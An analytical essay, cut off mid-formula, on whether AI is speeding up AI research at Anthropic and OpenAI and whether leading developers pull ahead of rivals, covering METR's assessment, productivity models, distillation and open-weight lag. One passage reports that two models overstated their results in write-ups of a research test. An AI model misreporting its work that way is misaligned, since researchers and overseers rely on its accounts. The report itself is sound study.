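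The "intern" can sometimes do several days' work, but the agents are still unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software.

Failures reduce the time saved, because researchers have to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and a failed attempt leaves nothing usable. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher spends an average of 2.1 hours per task, 29% less than by hand. If checking takes a full hour, the saving falls to 13%. Researchers can gain more by running several agents at once, but then they have more results to check.

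### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

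The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes internal models. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
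| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and METR found that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects what we can infer from the benchmarks alone.

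METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's own index may have understated its earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing benchmark scores across developers would understate its progress. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, so using that period as the baseline makes any later pace look faster.

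A single large jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was far ahead of its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case some of the jump came from extra compute and the pace could later drop back. Anthropic itself credited human research for the jump, and not help from AI. But later internal models kept up the fast pace. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and only the public models still fit the story of one jump at Mythos. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

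Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a marking scheme can grade, and METR is uncertain how far it extends to messier work. Measurement also gets harder as models become too capable for older tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with public models.

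### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has added 80% of the original pace, and without it the company would be improving 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the original, AI has added less than a quarter of the original pace. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain and thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

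Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That does not rule out growth in the compute used for experiments, which is the basis for Tadepalli's objection that AI deserves less than half of the credit. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor in Greenblatt's formula, labour produces 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. This calculation assumes that Anthropic could buy or free up research chips as fast as its researchers became more productive. If chips were too scarce or expensive for that, AI's share would be higher.

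Readers cannot check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR needs companies' cooperation for this kind of work, so it has some reason to avoid offending them, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

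According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In a confidential version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a similar figure, 1.97, from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress through AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

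### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

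Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments follows its previous trend, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 times as fast to double that rate and 9 times as fast to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10 times, or ten days of work per researcher for each calendar day.

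In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about 12 times from their best internal model. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people have been badly wrong about such questions before. The required speed-up is much smaller if Tadepalli is right about research compute. To make methods improve three times as fast by labour alone, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. If compute for experiments also tripled relative to its previous trend, they would only have to work three times as fast.

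That difference affects how strong the loop is. If a company's own models make its researchers nine times as fast, rivals would struggle to replace those models. If the models account for only a threefold speed-up and extra chips for the rest, a richer rival could make up for weaker models by buying more compute.

### What the companies report

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their use of AI. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work, because engineers may still decide what a program should do and check it, even if they type none of the code.

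In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so the models' errors could affect the estimate.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it would not by itself double progress. If AI did that part of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1.35 times. AI also helps with work that people lead, which could account for some of the remaining speed-up. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that a six-month trend will continue into the work that has so far been hardest to hand over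 to AI.

OpenAI's figures include its researchers' use of coding agents, which Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values at the per-token prices that outside customers pay. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Monthly doubling cannot last long, since a year of it would multiply use by more than 4,000. Agent use also measures effort, like the number of hours a team works. If it doubled every month while models improved at a steady rate, each token would contribute less and less.

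OpenAI cautioned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. Even so, many of its staff had the impression that agents were speeding up research considerably.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain.

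Research consists of writing code and of everything else, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, a researcher's output is proportional to

*C*^α × *N*^(1−α),

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work and α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets α at one half and assumes that AI does nothing for the other work. If *C* grows eightfold and *N* stays the same, output grows by the square root of eight, or 2.8.

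Researchers may change how they spend their time when coding gets faster, so Kwa also used a more general formula with a parameter σ, which describes how well extra code can replace other work. σ is near zero if extra code is almost worthless without more of the other work, and large if one can easily replace the other. The table shows the model's results for three values of σ, with researchers producing eight times as much code in every row.

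| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up in research overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

Researchers become a little under three times as productive whether code is a poor or a good replacement for other work. If it is a poor replacement, they write code very quickly and use the time they save on everything else. If it is a good replacement, they spend most of their day producing code, so the same eightfold increase in code requires a much smaller gain in speed.

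The estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, because AI tends to write more lines for the same function. When METR randomly allowed some developers to use AI in early 2025, those developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is Kwa's rough central figure, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the speed-up drops to 2.1.

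Researchers also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and many of these are worth little. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that researchers might be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The same square root would then give a speed-up of 1.6. Kwa's own estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

Greenblatt's formula implies that speed-ups of 1.6 to 2.8 times would make AI software progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast with the same research compute. Overall progress would speed up less, because faster researchers don't make training compute grow faster. If software previously accounted for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.15 to 1.4 times as fast. That is well below METR's figure of two, but Kwa's numbers date from the spring, before several better models came out, and don't include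 help with work other than coding.

More recent counts of code show how unreliable the measure has become. Anthropic reported in its filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The square root of that increase would imply that researchers were almost seven times as productive. Kwa used a different baseline, but it is hard to believe that the gain more than doubled in one quarter. Much of the new code probably took little effort to write and was of little use to research.

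### Can AI do the research by itself?

So far AI seems to speed up research mainly by carrying out people's ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could come up with a good idea of their own by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After the models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

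Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so the test could not show whether they would have discovered it. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A company that let such models choose its next training method would need people to repeat the important experiments, or it might base a large training run on an improvement that wasn't real.

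This test covered only one problem, and a developer might find 15% of a good method's gain useful if it cost only a few thousand dollars. An internal model with more compute and access to a company's own notes could do better. But another test had a similar outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

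Such failures are compatible with METR's assessment. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although some researchers at Anthropic saw early signs of such contributions. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time two used to take will find good ones sooner, even if none of the ideas comes from AI. Progress then depends on how many good ideas people have and how much compute they have to test them.

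Evidence from everyday work also suggests that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do alone. Forecasters often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given chance of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the ECI estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

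Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. The gap may also arise because the companies chose and graded their tasks differently, or because staff who know what agents can do give them harder jobs. Still, a 33-fold gap is too large to ignore. At that ratio, a model with a 40-hour benchmark horizon would have a horizon of little more than an hour in daily use.

### What staff believe and what trials measured

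Anthropic has long asked its staff how useful its models are. In May 2026, METR criticised the survey used in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, saying that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk from automating research, but based this on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do the whole job. Six months later, METR concluded that such an acceleration was probably under way.

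In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This was much larger than most outsiders believed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI and employees who did four times as much work per hour, in meetings as much as in programming. Redwood's researcher thought this very unlikely.

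The survey now looks less far-fetched, at least for the autumn. By Greenblatt's formula, making research staff four times as fast makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, and METR estimated a similar figure for Anthropic's models in October. Part of overall progress comes from training compute, so doubling the overall pace would require speeding up staff more than fourfold. The agreement does not show that the staff were right in April, when they had weaker models and some of the acceleration probably had other causes.

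A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives reason to be cautious about self-reported speedups from AI. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Checking and correcting the AI's suggestions took more time than the suggestions saved.

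AI tools were much weaker then than in late 2026, so the slowdown no longer applies. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help with their work were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. That problem gets worse as the tools improve. The earlier trial is still useful because it showed that even experts can misjudge the direction of an effect as well as its size.

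No public trial has measured this at a frontier developer with current models. Anthropic or OpenAI could give some teams the newest internal model a month before others and compare what the two groups achieved. The comparison would be noisy, because there are few teams and research results vary widely, but it would not rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

### When does the loop favour the leader?

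METR studied only one company, so its assessment cannot show whether AI has helped Anthropic more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's researchers have also been rapidly increasing their use of agents, and OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within eight days. If AI speeds up all the leading developers equally, the leader's advantage in time can shrink. A five-point lead equals 4.3 months when rivals gain 14 points a year, but only 2.1 months when they gain 28.

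Using AI to build AI favours the leader more when rivals cannot use the same model. Anthropic's August risk report described a model that the company planned to keep for internal use. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, the model scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But it did far better than Mythos 5 on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. A developer's advantage in research tools can therefore be larger than its general scores suggest.

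Suppose a leader keeps its best model to itself for three months, and using it makes the leader's progress 20% faster than it would be with the models its rivals have. If progress would otherwise be 14 points a year, this head start gains the leader an extra 0.7 points over the three months, equivalent to 18 days of progress. If the leader always had an advantage of this size, it would gain an extra 2.8 points a year. Some have proposed waiting periods before new models may do research, which would reduce the gain from a head start.

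Under the gap equation, that would not be enough for the leader to pull away at the catch-up rate of 2 used in the earlier example. If a five-point lead gives a company the 20% advantage, each point of lead adds 0.56 points a year, so *a* is 0.56. With a 50% advantage, *a* would be 1.4. Both are below 2, so the gap would settle at a fixed size. It would keep growing if catch-up were slow enough, or the advantage large enough, for *a* to exceed the catch-up rate. The answer depends mainly on how much better a developer's internal model is for research than the best model its rivals can use, and no developer has published that comparison.

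An exclusive model is of limited use without the compute to run it. Suppose 1,000 researchers each used $23,000 worth of agents a day, 250 days a year. At customer prices, this would cost $5.75 billion a year, more than OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024 but only about 12% of what it planned to spend on compute in 2026. The developer's own cost is probably lower, because customer prices normally include a profit. A large company can afford this, but a small one with an equally good model would have to ration its use.

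Agents also compete with experiments for chips. By Greenblatt's formula, moving a tenth of the chips from experiments to agents slows progress by about 5%, unless the extra agents make researchers at least 9% more productive. That is easy while agents save researchers a lot of routine work, but gets harder once researchers have more ideas ready to test than chips to test them on.

Limited compute could therefore weaken the loop for a company like Anthropic, which led in November with less compute than OpenAI. The company with the best internal model may not have the most chips for running agents and experiments. A leader with both would have the strongest feedback, but if it lacked chips, a rival with a slightly weaker model could run more copies and test more of their results.

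Some of the advantage may also come from knowing how to use the models well, for example how to divide a research project among many agents and catch their mistakes. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the company is right, rivals could get some of the same speed-up by learning its methods, even without its models.

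## How quickly do rivals catch up?

If being ahead made a company pull further ahead, the gap between the leader and its rivals should have grown since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2026, Epoch AI published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores for models released before and after GPT-4. The table lists every change of leader in those scores up to March 2026.

| Company taking the lead | Model | Release date | ECI | Days until another company led |
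|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.0 | 356 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 127.0 | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 136.0 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 145.1 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 84 |
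| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 70 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | about 95 |

OpenAI led about 82% of the time until June 2026, and no rival kept it out of first place for more than twelve weeks. Google took the lead three times and lost it within about three weeks each time, presumably because OpenAI already had its next model nearly ready.

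Some of these changes in the lead are too small to be certain. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3, but the uncertainty range for a recent model runs from about three points below its score to eight above. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo has no score, so Anthropic may not have led in March 2024.

The size of OpenAI's lead is better evidence of whether a lead compounds than how long OpenAI has held it. In July 2023, GPT-4 was 6.4 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2, or more than a year of progress at the pace of the time. In December 2024, o1 was 8.5 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, but ten weeks later Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of the best rival model, or a little over two months of progress. OpenAI's lead therefore shrank over these three years, even though it was nearly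 always in front. In the gap equation, this means that catch-up outweighed any feedback from being ahead. But most of this record comes from before AI gave researchers much help, so the feedback could be stronger now.

In the summer of 2026, it became harder to tell which model led. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A list of new benchmark records in The Aggregate Digest (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the top score in July, but named GPT-5.5 Pro, not Fable 5, as the previous best. The two reports probably differ because Epoch AI's estimates shifted as more test results came in.

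The choice of index can also change which model leads. In September, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on a different scale. In November, Fable 5.2 held a clear lead for about a week before OpenAI matched it.

### Companies that fell back and recovered

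Meta fell well behind the record, then closed most of the gap within a year. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B was one point below the record. In April 2025 Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points below, or about ten months of progress. A year later Muse Spark was only 2.6 points below, because Meta's score had risen 22 points in twelve months while the record had risen less than 13. By September 2026 Artificial Analysis had scored a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, about level with GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents.

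xAI caught up by using an unusual amount of compute. Grok 4 narrowly passed o3 in July 2025, two years after xAI's founding, and lost first place to GPT-5 four weeks later. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4's training took about 7.6 times as much compute as that of GPT-5, which scored 2.6 points higher. In February 2026 Grok 4.20 was still within two points of the record. But xAI has not turned its compute into a clear or lasting lead.

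Google's position has changed the most often. Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted Gemini's demise. In November, after Google released Gemini 4, Kan and colleagues admitted this was wrong. Even so, Google's best model scored 10.9% on their test of difficult professional work, against 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2.

### Independent discovery and copying

A company that is behind can find its own improvements. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and a way to store less data in memory while a model reads a long text. But in an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute can innovate faster than those with a lot. Testing whether an idea works at full size takes compute, and some ideas save more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google made many of the most important advances, including modern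 language models and reasoning models.

Copying an advance is easier than making it first because the leader has already shown that the approach works. A rival can put its whole team on making it work without first asking whether it is worth trying. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

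Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and several developers released their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and scored 3.9 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of Epoch's rough guess for o1.

But R1 did not quite match the full version of o1, which had come out in December. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* notes that R1 beat o1 on several tests, including a school mathematics competition, by 79.8% to 79.2%. On the ECI, which covers more tests, R1 was three points behind. It took until July 2025 for an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3, to pass o1. (Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and change it.)

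We also can't attribute all of this speed to copying. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major developer was already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. Some might have built reasoning models soon even without o1.

Companies with a lot of compute can also copy their rivals, especially when a smaller rival publishes its weights and methods. But copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Most of those experiments would be unnecessary if the two companies could simply copy the leader's methods.

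### Hiring

Researchers who change companies bring unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded the French company Mistral in 2023. That December, its Mixtral model scored 4.6 points higher than Meta's Llama 2, which was five months older and had used roughly the same training compute. The founders' experience presumably helped, as did five months of progress across the field.

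Hiring often favours the leaders, because they can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay in the United States. People move in both directions between leading companies and smaller ones.

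A rich company that has fallen behind can hire heavily from its rivals, as Meta did in 2025 to build its Superintelligence Labs, the team behind Muse Spark. The timing of Meta's recovery suggests that this worked. But Meta also had a lot of compute and gave up its old approach, so the new staff may deserve only part of the credit.

### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model pays for that model's answers, but not for the experiments and training that made it good. The best public example comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the results that Epoch AI compares. Model sizes count only the weights used for each token. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

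| Model | Size, billion weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

According to Epoch AI's comparison, distillation let the Qwen models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than they would otherwise have needed. For MATH, the reduction was a factor of hundreds or more. These figures differ so much that it is risky to treat either as the general saving. MATH is also too easy to separate these models well. The 7-billion-parameter student scores less than five points below R1 on MATH but 24 points below it on AIME.

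The results provide little evidence about subjects other than mathematics and science. They also depend on what Alibaba had already taught the Qwen models. DeepSeek was copying its own model and had all of R1's written reasoning, but a company copying a closed model has to get around the developer's efforts to hide that reasoning. Every student scored below its teacher, so the experiment gives no sign that distillation alone can take a company past the leader.

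On wider sets of tests, the saving appears smaller but still useful. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only one of several improvements. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, the model it learned from, yet people preferred the larger model's answers only 56% of the time. But GPT-5 mini scored 4.4 points lower on the ECI, a gap equal to nearly four months of progress.

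Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute a rival needs several-fold, but not tenfold. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. If distillation cut their needs to a quarter, they would still have a disadvantage of at least 2.5 to 1. Epoch AI thinks that copying the leaders' methods is also unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap, but it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would.

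### How much did Claude's outputs help Chinese developers?

Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as it takes to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. Lambert agreed that so much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

By July, however, Lambert argued in *Open models recap* that distillation mattered less and less. It helps most in supervised fine-tuning. A developer might train its model on Claude's outputs from agent tasks to get started in a new field, and gain a few months there. But models now acquire most of their strongest abilities in reinforcement learning.

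The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a strong model can grade a weaker one's attempts. Lambert replied that a large run has tens of millions of attempts, so having a frontier model grade them would be extremely expensive and slow. As a rough calculation, grading 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each means reading 1.5 trillion tokens, which would cost $12 million at Fable 5.2's price. A well-funded developer could afford that, but it would have to keep Anthropic from noticing that it was sending 15 times as much text as MiniMax may have collected, and its training would have to wait for the grades.

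It isn't clear that distilling from a stronger teacher model produces a better student model. Lambert says many researchers have tried to improve the best open set of reasoning examples, which came from an old model called QwQ-32B, by replacing its answers with those of stronger models. They have not found a reliable way to do it. One argument from Lambert's conversation with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect is that if distillation were enough, any company could match the leading Chinese models by distilling them, since their weights are open.

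Both still believe that Chinese developers probably use Claude's outputs, but that this explains only a small part of why these companies keep up. Other likely reasons are a growing supply of chips, including smuggled ones and ones in data centres abroad, and far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Anthropic. When Lambert asked about Moonshot's low costs, one of its engineers said it helped that the company was trying to catch up rather than push the frontier.

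Nobody outside these companies can measure how much distillation contributes to rivals' progress. Measuring this would require two copies of a model that differed only in whether their training examples came from Claude. Brand points out that a company publishing such a comparison would have to reveal how it got the data.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so their lag gives a rough idea of how far Chinese developers are behind. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

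That test is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

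The lag matters most for safety in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to prepare. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and others can easily remove the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks such as finding a flaw in a program. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

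AISI warned that these results could not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. An earlier Lyptus Research study, covered by The Decoder, found a lag of 5.7 months.

| Source | Published | Field | Lag in months |
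|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General (ECI) | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues make the most detailed case that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each. For reasoning models, the gap was 8.5 months. For agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

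However, this result comes from only three eras and depends on the model chosen. Matching GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, took six months. The frontier also keeps advancing while open models catch up. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, it was 6 points below the ECI record, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to nearly 8.

Faster progress can shorten catch-up times even if the gap in capability stays the same. Suppose open models are always 8 points behind closed ones. If the whole field gains 6 points a year, open models take 16 months to reach the level of today's best closed model. At 14 points a year, they take about seven months. The halving of catch-up time that Cloutier and colleagues found could therefore come mostly from faster progress across the field, without open models getting any closer to the frontier.

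Epoch AI's figures suggest that the general gap has widened slightly, from three months and 7 points to four months and 8 points. But the older estimate is an average over nearly three years, while the newer one covers five months. The newer estimate's 90% interval, 7 to 11 points, also includes the old value, so the gap may not have changed. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's later figure, from October, was 6–7 months, but the two organisations use different tests, so we can't tell whether the gap widened again.

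Experts disagree too. State of AI cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, suggested it might be widening. Lambert had expected rising costs to leave open models further behind, but said in July that the opposite seemed to be happening.

Part of the disagreement is about which tasks count. Open models are now good enough for a lot of ordinary programming, where further improvement matters less, but they may remain well behind in research. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more for the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but still preferred Fable for their daily work.

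### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these estimates compare released models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If a model is kept internal, rivals don't have the access they need to distil it, and outsiders cannot include it in a public index.

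Scores for generally available models can understate a developer's position. In April 2026, Anthropic's best such model, Claude Opus 4.7, was 3.2 points, or nearly three months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. But Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI later placed about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity.

We can correct for delayed releases if we know how long each company holds its models back. The true lead time is

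*L* = *R* + *H*_leader − *H*_rival,

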